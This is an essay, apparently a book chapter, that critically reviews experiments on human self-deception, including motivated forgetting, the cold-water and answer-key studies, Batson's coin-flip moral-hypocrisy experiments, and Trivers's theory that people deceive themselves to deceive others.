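In *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs*, Zimmermann (2020) gave participants an intelligence test and told them how they had done compared with some of the others. Good feedback had a lasting effect on what people believed about their performance, while the effect of bad feedback faded over time.

When Zimmermann asked participants a month later what their feedback had been, those who had done well remembered it better. Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2024), in *Selective Memory Equilibrium*, point out that there were only three things to remember. Even so, people with poor scores were more likely to say they could not recall, when another answer would have paid them more. The bias shrank when Zimmermann gave people more reason to be accurate, which fits the assumption that people forget more when they have less to lose by forgetting.

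The results are hard to reconcile with complete self-awareness. Participants presumably knew that they had received some feedback. If people tend to forget bad feedback, someone who can't remember hers has reason to suspect that it was bad, and her confidence should stay low. Bad feedback lost its effect, which suggests that participants were not suspicious enough of their gaps in memory, as in the second row of the table. In Ruth's situation, however, good news means hearing nothing, so we can't use the experiment to estimate π.

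Prati and Saucet (2025), in *Is motivated memory (just) a matter of mood?*, tested a rival explanation. People recall pleasant things more easily when they are in a good mood, and most people, especially the students who take part in experiments, are in a fairly good mood most of the time. So participants might remember good feedback because they feel good, even if they have no wish to protect their self-image.

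Prati and Saucet repeated Zimmermann's experiment but showed participants a video clip just before they recalled their feedback, to put them in a neutral, positive or negative mood. If mood were the explanation, people in a negative mood should have remembered bad feedback better than good, but they didn't. They still remembered the good feedback better. A survey of a representative sample of Americans gave the same result, even among people who said their mood was usually low.

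Prati and Saucet acknowledge that this rules out one explanation but doesn't prove that people forget because they want to. They also cite reviews of earlier research in which clinically depressed people remembered negative information better, so the bias is probably not universal.

Some evidence also goes against the model's assumption that people can't invent memories. Prati and Saucet describe a 2020 experiment in which Chew and colleagues showed participants puzzles from an intelligence test they had taken months earlier. Participants were more likely to forget puzzles they had failed, but they also "remembered" solving some that they had failed or had never seen. If Ruth might have made up the tutor's praise, remembering it should not fully reassure her either.

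Forgetting is also only one source of distorted beliefs. Maier and Quint (2025), in *The Interaction of Memory Imperfections*, had participants watch the prices of ten imaginary stocks. Some participants gained when prices rose and others when they fell. Three days later, they tended to remember more of the price movements that had suited them. Faulty recall explained only about half of the distortion in their beliefs. The rest came from drawing wrong conclusions from what they did remember, which the fully rational people in Bénabou and Tirole's model never do.

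### Feelings as evidence

Melnikoff and Strohminger (2024), in *Bayesianism and Wishful Thinking are Compatible*, argue that wishful thinkers may be reasoning correctly even if they forget nothing. Someone who sets herself a goal starts to have feelings about how things are going, such as a small thrill when they go better than expected. Melnikoff and Strohminger treat these feelings as extra information that only she has, and that tends to support the conclusion that suits her goal. Two people could therefore start with the same opinion, see the same evidence, and reach opposite conclusions because they wanted different things, even though both followed the rules of probability.

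They report five studies in support of this. Borghi and Shankar (2025), in *A Comment on "Bayesianism and Wishful Thinking are Compatible"*, checked the calculations. They fully reproduced the results of the first two studies after rewriting some of the code. They also found that the results of the first three held up when they included participants who had failed attention checks. They could not find the data for the fourth study and reproduced the fifth only in part.

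The studies support the claim that feelings influence what people conclude, but whether those conclusions are rational depends on the test that Nora's confidence failed. Ruth's thrill on rereading her first chapter should make her more hopeful only if she would be less likely to feel it about a bad chapter. If she overestimates how well her thrills track the quality of her work, she can reason correctly and still be too hopeful, like the partly naive student.

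## Cold water, recorded voices and answer keys: the laboratory evidence

Ellen is invented, so nobody can examine her to settle what she believes. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tried to produce self-deception in real people and to measure more than what those people say. The first experimenters hoped to find the traditional model's two contradictory beliefs in one person. Later researchers tested weaker claims, for example that people will fake evidence about themselves and then believe it.

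### Recorded voices

Many people dislike the sound of their own recorded voice, which gives them a motive not to recognise it. Gur and Sackeim (1979), in *Self-deception: A concept in search of a phenomenon*, used this dislike to look for self-deception as they defined it. On their definition, a person is self-deceived exactly when:

1. She holds two contradictory beliefs.
2. She holds them at the same time.
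3. She is not aware of holding one of them.
4. Something she wants or fears keeps her unaware of it.

Because one of the beliefs is unconscious, she never has to face the contradiction. This is how the definition is supposed to avoid the static paradox.

Gur and Sackeim had 60 undergraduates identify the speakers in voice recordings and measured their galvanic skin response as they listened. This response is a change in how well the skin conducts electricity when a person sweats slightly, and people tend to show it when they recognise their own voice. Some students said that a recording of themselves was someone else, but their skin reacted as if they had recognised it. Gur and Sackeim concluded that these students believed both that the voice was theirs and that it was not. Other measures suggested that the students did not know they had made a mistake.

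To test the fourth condition, they first led another 60 undergraduates to think they had succeeded or failed, which Gregg and Mahadevan (2014), in *Self-Deception*, say was done with results on a bogus examination. Students who thought they had failed were less likely to identify their own voices, while those who thought they had succeeded made more mistakes about other people's.

These results show contradictory beliefs only if a skin response is a sign of belief. Mele doubts that it is, because the body may react to a familiar sound more readily than the mind forms a belief about it. Similarly, someone can flinch at a stick on a path without believing it is a snake. Sackeim accepted Mele's point in a 1988 paper.

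William Douglas and Keith Gibbins raised a different problem in 1983, when they got similar results with the voices of people the listeners knew. In a later exchange, *Voice recognition and self-deception* (Gibbins and Douglas, 1985) reported almost exactly the same results when the voice was not the listener's own. So even if the skin response reveals a belief, that belief may only be "I know this voice", which is compatible with "this isn't my voice".

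Sackeim and Gur replied that their case also rested on experiments in which they varied people's motives. Gibbins and Douglas thought these results had other explanations too. For example, a student who has just heard that she failed may be slower to say "that's me" about any voice, and a student who is pleased with himself may be quicker. This would change the pattern of mistakes even if neither student held a hidden belief.

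In a later comment on Mele's paper, Gibbins added that people usually hold beliefs with some doubt. A student who is 60 per cent sure that a voice isn't hers could deny that it is hers and still react to the possibility.

Researchers still use skin responses to look for self-deception. In a recent experiment, participants sweated most when lying and least when telling the truth, according to PsyPost's *Your body exhibits subtle physiological changes when you engage in self-deception*. When they weren't sure how well they had performed, their responses fell in between. *The Body Knows What the Mind Does Not* (2026) suggests that in these cases they may have been telling a "partial lie", or may have deceived themselves before deceiving someone else. But they didn't know for certain how well they had performed, so they had no such knowledge to hide from themselves, and uncertainty alone may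 make people sweat a little more.

### Cold water

In 1984 George Quattrone and Amos Tversky ran an experiment at a medical facility that Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010), in *Self-deception as self-signalling*, consider perhaps the cleanest challenge to accounts like Mele's. Participants held a forearm in circulating cold water until they could no longer stand the pain. The experimenters then told them about an inborn heart condition that shortens life, and said that doctors could detect it by measuring how exercise changed a person's tolerance of cold.

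They told some participants that a bad heart would increase their tolerance of the cold, and others that it would decrease it. Everyone then pedalled an exercise bike for a minute and went back to the cold water.

Most participants changed how long they lasted in the direction that meant good news. Exercise alone can't explain this, because the two groups did the same exercise and their times changed in opposite directions. Yet most participants denied trying to change anything. The significant minority who admitted trying were pessimistic about their hearts.

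Quattrone and Tversky argued that many participants who denied trying to change their result believed their denial but also believed, without being aware of it, that they had tried. Mele accepts that many of them were trying and that most of the denials were sincere, but he thinks we can explain what a participant did without the hidden belief, by supposing only that she wanted a healthy heart and believed that a certain change would be a sign of one. Her wish could also lead her to believe that she wasn't trying. Quattrone and Tversky themselves suggested that this would be easy to believe, because most people think they have no control over their pain threshold and so can't see how they could have shifted it on purpose.

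Mijović-Prelec and Prelec reply that whatever made participants shift their tolerance must have registered both their natural limit and the false one. But a woman who hopes to last longer only has to feel, each time she thinks of taking her arm out of the water, that it is a little too soon. She doesn't need to know when she would otherwise have stopped.

The story about the heart may also have changed how much the water hurt. If the pain was milder when enduring it was good news, some of the people who denied trying were right. This can't be the whole explanation, since others admitted to trying, but we can't tell from the experiment how many participants it applies to.

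Researchers have seen similar behaviour outside the cold-water test. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec cite studies in which people adjusted their answers to personality questionnaires, their ways of solving problems and their pledges to charity so that the result reflected well on them. In another experiment, women changed their tolerance of pain to get good news about the future quality of their skin, but their ratings of their own effort implied that they had done the opposite.

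A participant who sincerely denies trying is mistaken about her own goal. Her choices steer toward a good diagnosis, but she believes she is just taking her arm out when it hurts too much. Rebecca made the same mistake about why she moved to California, but here the experimenters could change the motive and watch the behaviour change with it.

### Good news from one's own behaviour

Staying in the water longer doesn't make the heart healthier. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec call this behaviour self-signalling, which means acting to give oneself good news about a trait that the act does not change. It works only if people can't observe the trait directly and have to infer it from what they do.

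In their model, a person chooses the action x with the highest total value:

V(x) = u(x) + λ × Σ v(θ) p(θ | x)

Here u(x) is the value of the action in itself, such as the discomfort of x seconds in the water. The trait is θ, v(θ) is how good or bad it would feel to learn that one has it, and p(θ | x) is the probability the person assigns to having it after seeing themselves do x. The sum is the average value of this news, and λ is how much the person cares about the news compared with everything else.

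Suppose that without any attempt to cheat, people with healthy hearts last 40 seconds and people with bad hearts last 30. Tom would naturally last 30. At the start, his credence that his heart is healthy is 0.5. Learning that it is healthy would be worth 100 points to him, learning that it isn't would be worth 0, and λ is 0.5. Ten more seconds of pain would cost him 20 points. (These numbers are invented.)

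If Tom doesn't realise that he cares about the news, he takes his behaviour at face value. Lasting 40 seconds convinces him that he is healthy, and that belief is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50 points to him. So he stays in the water and takes comfort in a false belief.

Now suppose Tom fully understands his motive and knows that anyone with a bad heart would also hold out for 40 seconds. He then learns nothing from lasting that long, and his credence stays at 0.5. But if he took his arm out at 30 seconds, he would be certain that his heart was bad. Staying in is worth 0.5 × 50 = 25 points and leaving is worth 0, so he still puts up with 20 points of pain to avoid that certainty.

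Tom has therefore lost his false belief by coming to know himself, but he still fakes the evidence. Like Nora, he is too well informed to take comfort from it.

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec illustrate this with an incident one of them saw at a gathering of doctoral students. A student who had produced nothing in about six years announced that she would finish her dissertation within the year. A friend laughed and said she never would, and she threw a glass of sherry over him.

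She may have believed what she said. Or she may have known that her prospects were poor and made such announcements as a kind of ritual. On this second reading, saying "I will finish" would not have convinced her, but saying "I won't finish" would have, so she avoided saying it and her friend said it for her.

### A hundred Korean characters

To test the model, Mijović-Prelec and Prelec showed 100 Korean characters to 85 Princeton students who could not read them. The students classified each character as more "male-like" or more "female-like" and earned two cents whenever they agreed with the majority of an earlier group.

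They then saw the same characters in a different order. Before each one appeared, they guessed whether it would be male or female, and a correct guess earned another two cents. The order was random, so they could guess correctly only by luck. Sometimes a student guessed "male" and then saw a character that looked female to her. She could admit that her guess was wrong, or decide that the character looked male after all. Changing her mind could not make her guess correct, because the earlier group had already fixed the answers, and it would probably lose her the two cents for classifying the character correctly.

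Some students competed for a $40 bonus that went to the three most accurate classifiers. For others, the bonus went to the three best guessers, so they had a stronger motive to think their guesses were right. The table shows how often the answers formed each pattern. (It counts the mirror image of each pattern too.)

| First answer, guess, second answer | Bonus for classifying | Bonus for guessing |
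|---|---|---|
| Male, male, male | 42.2% | 43.8% |
| Male, female, male (admits the guess was wrong) | 27.8% | 24.3% |
| Male, female, female (changes answer to fit the guess) | 18.3% | 23.4% |
| Male, male, female (changes answer against the guess) | 11.7% | 8.6% |

People who look twice at an ambiguous shape sometimes change their minds, and the last row shows how often this happened when it didn't help their guess. Changes that fitted the guess were more common by 6.6 percentage points in one group and 14.8 in the other. A guess may draw people's attention to features that match it, but this should happen equally in both groups. The difference between the groups suggests that the wish to have guessed correctly also affected their answers.

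The students with the strongest bias agreed with their own guesses 76 per cent of the time. To believe these answers, they would have had to think they could predict a random sequence three times out of four. They gave such answers quickly, and their confidence did not rise afterwards. Students with a moderate bias agreed with their guesses 63 per cent of the time and did become more confident. This fits the model's two versions of Tom, with the moderate students believing their answers and the most biased students continuing to give answers they did not believe.

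However, Mijović-Prelec and Prelec did not measure awareness directly, and average confidence did not differ significantly among the three groups. Some of the strongly biased students may also have misunderstood the rules and thought that calling a character male would make their guess count as correct. If so, they would have been trying to cheat the experimenters, which would also explain why they answered quickly without becoming more confident.

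### Answer keys

Tom has to fake a test result before it can mislead him, but in *Temporal view of the costs and benefits of self-deception*, Chance, Norton and colleagues (2011) studied people who already had a flattering result and good reason to discount it. National Geographic's *People don't know when they're lying to themselves* describes the experiment. Seventy-six students took a maths test, and half of them could see the answers at the bottom of the page. All the students then predicted their scores on a longer test, knowing that it would have no answer key. Those who had seen the answers predicted 81 per cent on average, and the others predicted 72. Neither group did better than the other on the second test.

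Chance and her colleagues also asked 36 people to imagine being in the experiment. Those who imagined having the answers expected a higher score on the first test but didn't expect this to raise their prediction for the second. They foresaw the cheating but not the self-deception, which is hard to explain if people deceive themselves deliberately.

Students might have predicted high scores to avoid admitting that they had cheated. In another version, participants could earn up to $20, depending on their second score and how accurately they had predicted it. Those who had seen the answers still predicted scores that were too high and earned less as a result, so if they were only saving face, they were willing to lose money to do it.

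A more serious objection is that their mistake may not have required wishful thinking. An answer often seems obvious once you have seen it, so an honest student who "checked" one could easily overestimate how much she would have known without looking. The British Psychological Society describes other research in which people who had cheated were more likely to say they had known the answer all along, but points out that they may have been lying.

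Some of the evidence does suggest that motives matter, because praise made the error larger. Among students who had seen the answers, those who then received a certificate for their high score predicted even higher scores for the second test. The certificate made no difference to students who had not seen the answers.

The records of two researchers who worked on the answer-key study, Francesca Gino and Dan Ariely, are also a reason for caution. In 2021 PNAS, which had published the study, retracted a different paper by Gino, Ariely and three other researchers because one experiment contained fabricated data. In 2025 Harvard revoked Gino's tenure after finding that she had committed research misconduct in other work. Gino and Ariely both deny fabricating data.

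This makes work by other teams especially valuable. One team in China replicated the answer-key effect in *The Effect of Negative Feedback on Positive Beliefs in Self-Deception*. In *Self-Deception Reduces Cognitive Load*, researchers at Hunan Normal University also measured self-deception by the gap between predicted and actual scores.

### How long the belief lasts

In *The slow decay and quick revival of self-deception*, Chance, Gino and colleagues (2015) examined what happens when people who have seen the answers go on taking tests without them. Seventy-one participants took four tests of ten trivia questions each, earning 25 cents for every correct answer. The half who had an answer key for Test 1 scored 7.89 on average, while the others scored 4.51. Before each later test, participants looked over the questions, so they could see that there was no key, and predicted their score.

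In a second study with 148 participants, one group had the answer key for Tests 1 and 3. The table shows how many more questions people expected to get right than they did. A minus sign means they did better than expected.

| Group | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, key for Test 1 | 1.34 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| First study, no key | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Second study, key for Tests 1 and 3 | 0.51 | (had the key) | 0.47 |
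| Second study, no key | −0.37 | −0.17 | −0.09 |

In the first study, one disappointing score did not correct people's expectations, but by Test 4 the error in their expectations was no longer statistically significant. In the second study, participants used the answer key a second time, and the error was significant again on Test 4. Chance and her colleagues conclude that self-deception fades slowly under honest feedback and returns quickly.

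The evidence that self-deception fades is better than the evidence that it comes back. The error that had supposedly disappeared in the first study was 0.42 of a question, and the error that had supposedly returned in the second was 0.47. Only the second error was statistically significant, partly because that study had 80 people with an answer key and the first had 36.

The conclusion has more support when each group is compared with the people who never had a key. The difference on Test 2 was 0.88 in both studies, but by Test 4 it had fallen to 0.25 in the first study and only to 0.56 in the second. To be sure that the second key caused the larger remaining difference, the researchers would have needed a group in the same study who received the key only once.

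Even on Test 2, the first study's participants expected to score 6.28, well below the 7.89 they had scored with the key. They knew the key had helped but underestimated how much. This is the partial self-knowledge that Bénabou and Tirole represented with π.

The error was concentrated among people who scored high on a questionnaire about self-deceptive tendencies. Scores on a separate scale for trying to impress others did not predict the error, which is further evidence that people weren't just saving face. But such questionnaires don't always work. Von Hippel's *Self-Serving Bias and Self-Deception* describes experiments in which a self-report measure failed to predict who would cheat in a self-deceptive way.

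### Why vagueness helps

Participants in von Hippel's experiments cheated on maths problems only when they could excuse the cheating as unintentional. Chance and her colleagues gave their participants a similar excuse. The researchers told them that they could check their answers, but added, "please do your own work". Someone who looked at the answer key could tell herself that she was only checking.

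In *Self-deception requires vagueness*, Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010) explain why such excuses matter by distinguishing observation from intervention. A thermometer reading of 39 degrees is normally a sign of fever, but if you have just held the thermometer against a radiator, the reading is no evidence about your health, because you caused it yourself. They propose that people who deceive themselves in this way intervene in their own behaviour and then treat it as something they merely observed.

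In four experiments, researchers asked participants to track a dot as quickly as they could. They told some participants that speed was a sign of above-average intelligence, and others that it was a sign of below-average intelligence. Participants deceived themselves when the feedback on their performance used vague terms, but not when it gave precise values.

Someone who hears only that she was "quick" can put this down to natural ability. An exact time may make it harder to ignore how much she changed her speed. But precise feedback may also make people think the experimenters will notice any faking, in which case they would fake less without being more honest with themselves.

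The other experiments suggest that a precise result prevents self-deception only if it also makes clear how much a person's own interference contributed to it. The trivia scores were exact, yet people still drew the wrong conclusion from them because they couldn't tell how many questions they would have answered correctly without the key. In the Korean experiment, Mijović-Prelec and Prelec found little evidence that students changed their answers more often for ambiguous characters. But the students never learned whether any answer was correct, so they could doubt even a clear case.

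### Two beliefs at once

In all these experiments, a single false belief and a wish can account for what people did. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec describe a patient who might be an exception. After a stroke in the right side of his brain, he seemed unaware of anything on his left. In an experiment where he had to say whether a target was present, he searched for a while and answered hesitantly when there was none. When there was a target on the left, he said "no" much faster, about as fast as he detected targets on the right.

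Mijović-Prelec and Prelec argue that the patient must have noticed the target, since he stopped looking for it elsewhere. In their view, his answer expressed one belief and its speed expressed the opposite. This is better evidence than a skin response because he controlled how long he searched. But some process short of belief could have ended the search, as Mele suggested for the voices. And nothing in the case shows that he wanted the target to be absent, so even if he had both beliefs, he may not have been deceiving himself.

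Mele ended his paper by challenging readers to produce convincing evidence of a self-deceiver who believes something and its opposite at the same time. These experiments don't meet that challenge, but they do give good evidence that wishes distort what people conclude about themselves, and that people will work for a welcome result while denying that they are doing so.

The lack of evidence for contradictory beliefs may be partly due to limits on what psychologists can do to volunteers. In a reply to Mele, the philosopher Christian Perring suggested that people intentionally deceive themselves mostly when they come across very upsetting evidence, such as signs that a marriage is ending. Researchers can't ethically give people such news as an experiment. They could study people who receive it in real life, but Perring doubted that those people would want to answer questions about it or would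 answer reliably.

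## People who flip a coin and ignore it: deceiving oneself about one's motives

The people in the cold-water experiment who denied trying were wrong about their own goal, but their mistake harmed nobody else. In the late 1990s, the American psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues looked for the same kind of mistake in people who had just treated a stranger unfairly.

Each participant had to divide two tasks between herself and another participant. One task was easy and earned a raffle ticket for a $30 prize, while the other was dull and earned nothing. She chose alone behind a closed door, and the other participant would never meet her or find out that anyone had chosen.

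*In a Very Different Voice* (Batson et al., 1997) reports three small studies of this kind with 80 female undergraduates. When the instructions did not mention morality, 16 out of 20 took the good task. *Moral Hypocrisy and Acting for Reasons* (Sie, 2015) reports that those who took it rated their choice 4.4 on average, on a scale from 1 (not morally right) to 9 (morally right), while those who gave it away rated theirs 8.4.

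In another version, the experimenters left a coin in a sealed plastic wrapper and said that earlier participants had thought it fairest to give both people an equal chance. Ten of the 20 participants flipped the coin. Nine of those ten took the good task, the same proportion as among those who never unwrapped the coin.

Nine of the ten people who flipped the coin took the good task. A fair coin would favour nine or more of ten people only about 1 per cent of the time, so some of the flippers must have ignored the result. If the coin favoured five of the ten, as one would expect, four of the five who lost the toss took the good task anyway. Yet people who took the good task after flipping rated their choice at 7.11, while those who took it without flipping rated theirs at 3.56.

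### A labelled coin and a mirror

To check whether the high ratings came only from people who won the toss honestly, Batson's team secretly watched participants through a tiny gap in the paper covering a window. People who flipped the coin and ignored the result rated their choice at 5.56, while people who took the good task without flipping rated theirs at 3.89. Batson, Thompson and Chen conclude in *Moral hypocrisy: addressing some alternatives* that honest winners do not explain the difference. But 5.56 is barely above the middle of the scale, so the cheats seem to have given themselves some credit for flipping without believing they had been fair.

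Batson's 1999 paper, *Moral Hypocrisy: Appearing Moral to Oneself Without Being So*, considers two ways participants might have taken the good task regardless of the coin toss and still seen themselves as moral. With an ordinary coin, a participant can decide after the toss that heads meant she got the good task. Or she can recognize what she has done but avoid comparing it with her idea of fairness.

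To rule out the trick with heads and tails, the experimenters labelled one side of the coin as giving the good task to the participant and the other side as giving it to the other person. People who flipped it still took the good task far more often than chance would predict. The experimenters then hung a mirror in the room, because earlier research had found that people cheat less when something draws their attention to themselves. With the mirror there, people who flipped the coin divided the tasks fairly. Even among those who didn't flip, the share who took the good task fell to 62 per cent.

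The mirror worked only if the experimenters had mentioned the fair standard beforehand. If they hadn't, some participants changed their standard to fit what they did. Four said the most moral choice was to take the good task oneself, an answer Batson's team had never received before.

Batson counted this as more hypocrisy, but Sie thinks these participants may have been honest. She imagines someone who kneels to help a stranger pick up spilled groceries and sees an expensive bracelet on the ground. If another helper arrives a moment later, the finder doesn't owe him an equal chance at it. Similarly, a participant who happened to be given the choice may have done nothing wrong by taking the good task, and may have said it was wrong only because the experimenters had raised the question of fairness.

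If so, many of Batson's participants did not break any standard they really held. This is a fair defence of those who didn't toss the coin, but it is less convincing for someone who tossed it, lost and took the good task anyway, since she had apparently accepted the rule until it went against her. The groups were very small, often ten or twenty people, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

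### Did they mean to be fair?

People who overrule a coin may know what they are doing. Lönnqvist, Irlenbusch and Walkowitz (2014), in *Moral hypocrisy: impression management or self-deception?*, found that people would let a supposedly fair coin decide how much money they got only if they could manipulate the result. Someone who insists on being able to cheat presumably suspects she will want to. They also reported, in an earlier version of the paper, that people who valued conformity tended to be more hypocritical, which suggests that hypocrites want to look good to others.

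Batson's team found almost the opposite when the experimenter offered to flip the coin. Of the participants who wanted to use the coin, 80 per cent accepted, which gave them no chance to cheat. But only 25 per cent did so when doing the dull task badly would bring mild electric shocks, and half of the participants then took the good task without using a coin. Batson called this "overpowered integrity", meaning that people sincerely intend to be fair but give in when fairness demands too much of them.

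The stakes may explain the disagreement, because Lönnqvist's participants were dividing money, and a raffle ticket is easy to give up. Both findings could occur even if the flipper had no false belief about her goal when she picked up the coin. She may have meant to be fair and then cheated out of weakness, or she may have been a hypocrite who planned to cheat. She deceived herself only if she later believed that she had been fair. The evidence that anyone believed this comes from ratings that participants gave to experimenters they may have wanted to impress.

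### Not finding out, and not remembering

People can also protect their opinion of themselves by not learning what their choices do to others. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), Dana, Weber and Kuang studied a game in which one person can either take $6 and leave $1 for a stranger, or take $5 and leave $5. Most people choose the even split, according to *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006), a Marginal Revolution blog post about the experiment.

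The researchers then hid the stranger's payments. A participant could see which option paid her more, but she had to click a button, which was free, to learn which was better for the stranger. Many participants chose not to click, and generosity fell. It also fell when two people chose together and the stranger lost out only if both were selfish, so neither would be solely to blame.

A purely selfish person would take the $6 whether or not she knew the stranger's payment, and a person who wanted a fair result would click to see it. People who share when they know, but take the $6 when they can avoid knowing, seem to want something else, such as not having to think of themselves as selfish. They might instead want to impress the researchers. *Exploiting moral wiggle room: Illusory preference for fairness?* (Larson and Capra, 2009) reports the same result in a double-blind experiment, meant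 to keep the experimenters from knowing who chose what, which makes this explanation less likely.

The participant who doesn't click resembles Speer, who never asked about the camp. She hasn't formed any belief about the stranger's payment, but she may have a false belief about herself if she goes home thinking that she would have shared had she known.

People who know what they did can still misremember it later. In *Motivated misremembering of selfish decisions*, Carlson, Maréchal and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments with 3,190 people, who each divided money with five anonymous partners. After an arithmetic test, which took about five minutes in the laboratory versions, participants had to recall the average share they had given away. They were paid more for accurate answers but still tended to remember giving more than they had.

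In all but the first experiment, participants said what they considered fair before they divided any money. The bias came mainly from those who then gave less than they had called fair. In one experiment with 604 people, 143 did so and, on average, remembered being more generous than they were. The other 461 showed no such bias, including those who gave little but considered that amount fair.

People who had given *more* than they thought fair did not remember giving less than they had. This rules out the innocent explanation that people who can't remember what they gave assume they did what they think is right. That assumption would have lowered the amounts these people remembered.

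Carlson and colleagues also made a new group copy earlier participants' transfers exactly, and told the new group that they were not responsible for the amounts. Overall, this group had no significant bias. Among those whose forced transfers fell below their own standard, the 79 who felt some responsibility flattered themselves, but the 138 who felt none did not. However, the researchers did not assign who would feel responsible, and they acknowledge that the two sets may have differed in other ways.

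The effect is modest. Of the 143 people who fell short in the experiment above, only 64 made any error. Some of them may have remembered correctly but misreported it, willing to lose part of the bonus to look better. Carlson and colleagues think this unlikely because the choices were anonymous, and because people who generally care about making a good impression showed hardly more bias than others.

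### One act, several motives

People who misremember what they did can also be wrong about why they did it, because people seem to work out their motives partly from their conduct. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often explain their own behaviour much as an observer would, by picking a plausible cause. In one of their studies, shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They preferred the far-right pair to the far-left pair by almost four to one, but none gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had affected their choice when asked.

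The shoppers made an honest error, since they had no obvious wish to hide the effect of position from themselves. But someone who has to guess at her own motives can easily let a wish influence the guess. She only has to accept the flattering explanation on less evidence than she would demand for an unflattering one, as in Mele's account of Ellen.

Most actions have several possible explanations. In Sie's example, a woman gets up in the morning because her alarm has gone off, because her children have to go to school, because she has promised to see a colleague, and perhaps because she feels energetic. If someone asks her why she got up, she will probably mention whichever reason suits the occasion. She can be wrong about which reason mattered most even if everything she says is true.

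Suppose Anna flips Batson's coin and honestly wins the good task. Both a fair person and a selfish one would keep it, so keeping it doesn't show which she is. She could have found out only by losing the flip. By the rough estimate above, four out of five people who lost took the good task anyway. Most of the honest winners might therefore have cheated too if they had lost, but they could leave the laboratory thinking they were fair, and nothing they had done would contradict that belief.

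Beliefs about the world are often easier to correct than beliefs about one's own motives. Ellen will eventually see her marks in her teacher's book. But nobody has a record of what Anna would have done if the coin had landed the other way, and her goal depends partly on that.

Many philosophers would say that this treats Anna too much like an observer of herself. Elizabeth Anscombe argued in *Intention* (1957) that people know what they are intentionally doing without observing themselves. She described a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the detective's list doesn't match what's in the basket, the list is wrong, but if the man's own list doesn't match, the mistake is in what he bought. Like the man's list, an intention sets out what a person is to do. On this view, Anna knows that she intends to flip the coin because she has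 decided to, and she doesn't need evidence for it.

Anscombe's view explains why people seldom have to wonder what they are about to do. But Anna can decide to flip the coin without knowing how much the raffle ticket influenced her or what she will do if she loses. She can know her intention perfectly and still be wrong about the goal her choices serve. The two views conflict only if we assume that an intention and a goal are the same thing.

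Mistakes about motives need not be flattering, either. Sie points out that people learn much of morality by taking part in it, the way they learn to behave in traffic, and so can act for good reasons they could not state. Someone who helps a neighbour and calls it a whim may have acted out of kindness without realising it.

### Hiding a motive from oneself to hide it from others

The American biologist Robert Trivers thought that some mistakes about oneself are useful. He set out the idea in 1976 in his foreword to Richard Dawkins's book *The Selfish Gene*. In outline:

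1. Animals can gain by deceiving one another.
2. Because of this, natural selection favours animals that are good at spotting deception.
3. A deceiver who knows what she is up to may give herself away, for example by looking nervous.
4. A deceiver who is unaware of her real motive shows no such signs.
5. So natural selection also favours some self-deception, which keeps certain facts and motives out of consciousness.

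Von Hippel and Trivers (2011), in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, describe other benefits of self-deception. Lying takes mental effort, which a person saves if she believes her own story. If others discover the falsehood, they may punish her less for it. Overconfident people also gain socially from appearing confident. Von Hippel and Trivers suggest that one person can be both deceiver and deceived because the truth may survive in an unconscious memory or attitude while the person consciously believes the false version.

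For natural selection to favour self-deception, the advantage with others has to outweigh the harm of being wrong. A hunter who convinces everyone, including himself, that the ice is thick may fall through it. Being wrong about a motive is often safer, because a person can pursue a goal without knowing that she has it. Rebecca reaches California and Josh whether or not she admits why she went. So Trivers's argument seems stronger for motives than for most facts about the world. (A later case considers the same argument about AI systems, where training does the selecting.)

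### Persuading other people

In *Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion*, Smith, Trivers and von Hippel (2017) asked people to write a persuasive essay about a man called Mark. According to Scientific American's *Living a Lie*, participants who had to present Mark as good did not wait for a complete picture of him once they had the information they needed. They came to think better of him, and other participants found their essays more convincing. People paid to present him as bad showed the opposite pattern.

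This fits Trivers's theory, but a writer who has collected mostly favourable facts about Mark also has better material for a favourable essay, whatever she privately thinks of him. The experiment also provides little evidence about the signs of nervousness on which Trivers's argument depends, because people reading an essay can't see its writer.

In *Deception and self-deception*, Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019) gave 288 participants an intelligence test. The researchers told half of them that they could earn €15 by convincing other participants, in brief face-to-face meetings, that they had done well. Everyone then stated in private how likely they thought they were to be among the two best in their group of four, under a payment scheme that rewarded honest answers.

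Two people in every four are in the top two, so accurate answers would have averaged 50 per cent. The answers of people who knew nothing about the meetings averaged 57.8 per cent, and those of people who expected to persuade someone averaged 62.0 per cent.

The 4.2-point difference was barely statistically significant, and would not have been significant without one participant in the comparison group who put their chances at 5 per cent. The researchers repeated this part of the experiment with 400 new people and got a clearer result, with averages of 54.4 and 60.8.

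To find out whether confidence makes people more persuasive, Schwardmann and van der Weele needed some participants to be more confident than others by luck. Before the meetings, a computer showed each contestant a ball from one of two virtual urns. If she was in the top two, the ball came from an urn with 15 black balls and 5 red ones; otherwise, it came from one with 5 black and 15 red. A black ball was therefore good news, but on average one ball in four was misleading.

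In each meeting, the contestant said in one sentence how likely she was to be in the top two. An "employer" looked at her for a few seconds and later wrote down his own estimate. For every percentage point that the ball added to a contestant's private confidence, the employer's estimate rose by about 0.32 of a point. Roughly half of this rise came from the number she stated, and the rest seems to have come from how she looked and sounded.

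Together, the two results give an idea of how much the self-deception helped. Expecting to persuade someone raised confidence by 4.2 points, which would have raised an employer's estimate by about 1.3 percentage points (0.32 × 4.2). With the larger difference from the second experiment, the gain is about two points. Evolution can work with small advantages, but only if the disadvantages are smaller still, and the experiment didn't measure those.

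The researchers also gave some employers a three-minute lesson in spotting liars. If Trivers is right, sincere confidence should matter more when the listener is good at detecting faking. Very few contestants in these sessions happened to get a misleading ball, so it was hard to separate the effect of confidence from that of ability. Taken at face value, the results contradicted the prediction, since trained employers recognised ability and did not respond to confidence.

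Other studies support parts of the theory. Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) found that when people expected to persuade others, they overestimated their performance more and sought feedback likely to flatter them. They also became more persuasive as their confidence rose. Outside the laboratory, Lamba and Nityananda (2014), in *Self-Deceived Individuals Are Better at Deceiving Others*, found that observers overrated overconfident people and underrated underconfident ones. Schwardmann and van der Weele point out that correlations like this could have another cause. An outgoing person, for instance, might be both more confident and better liked.

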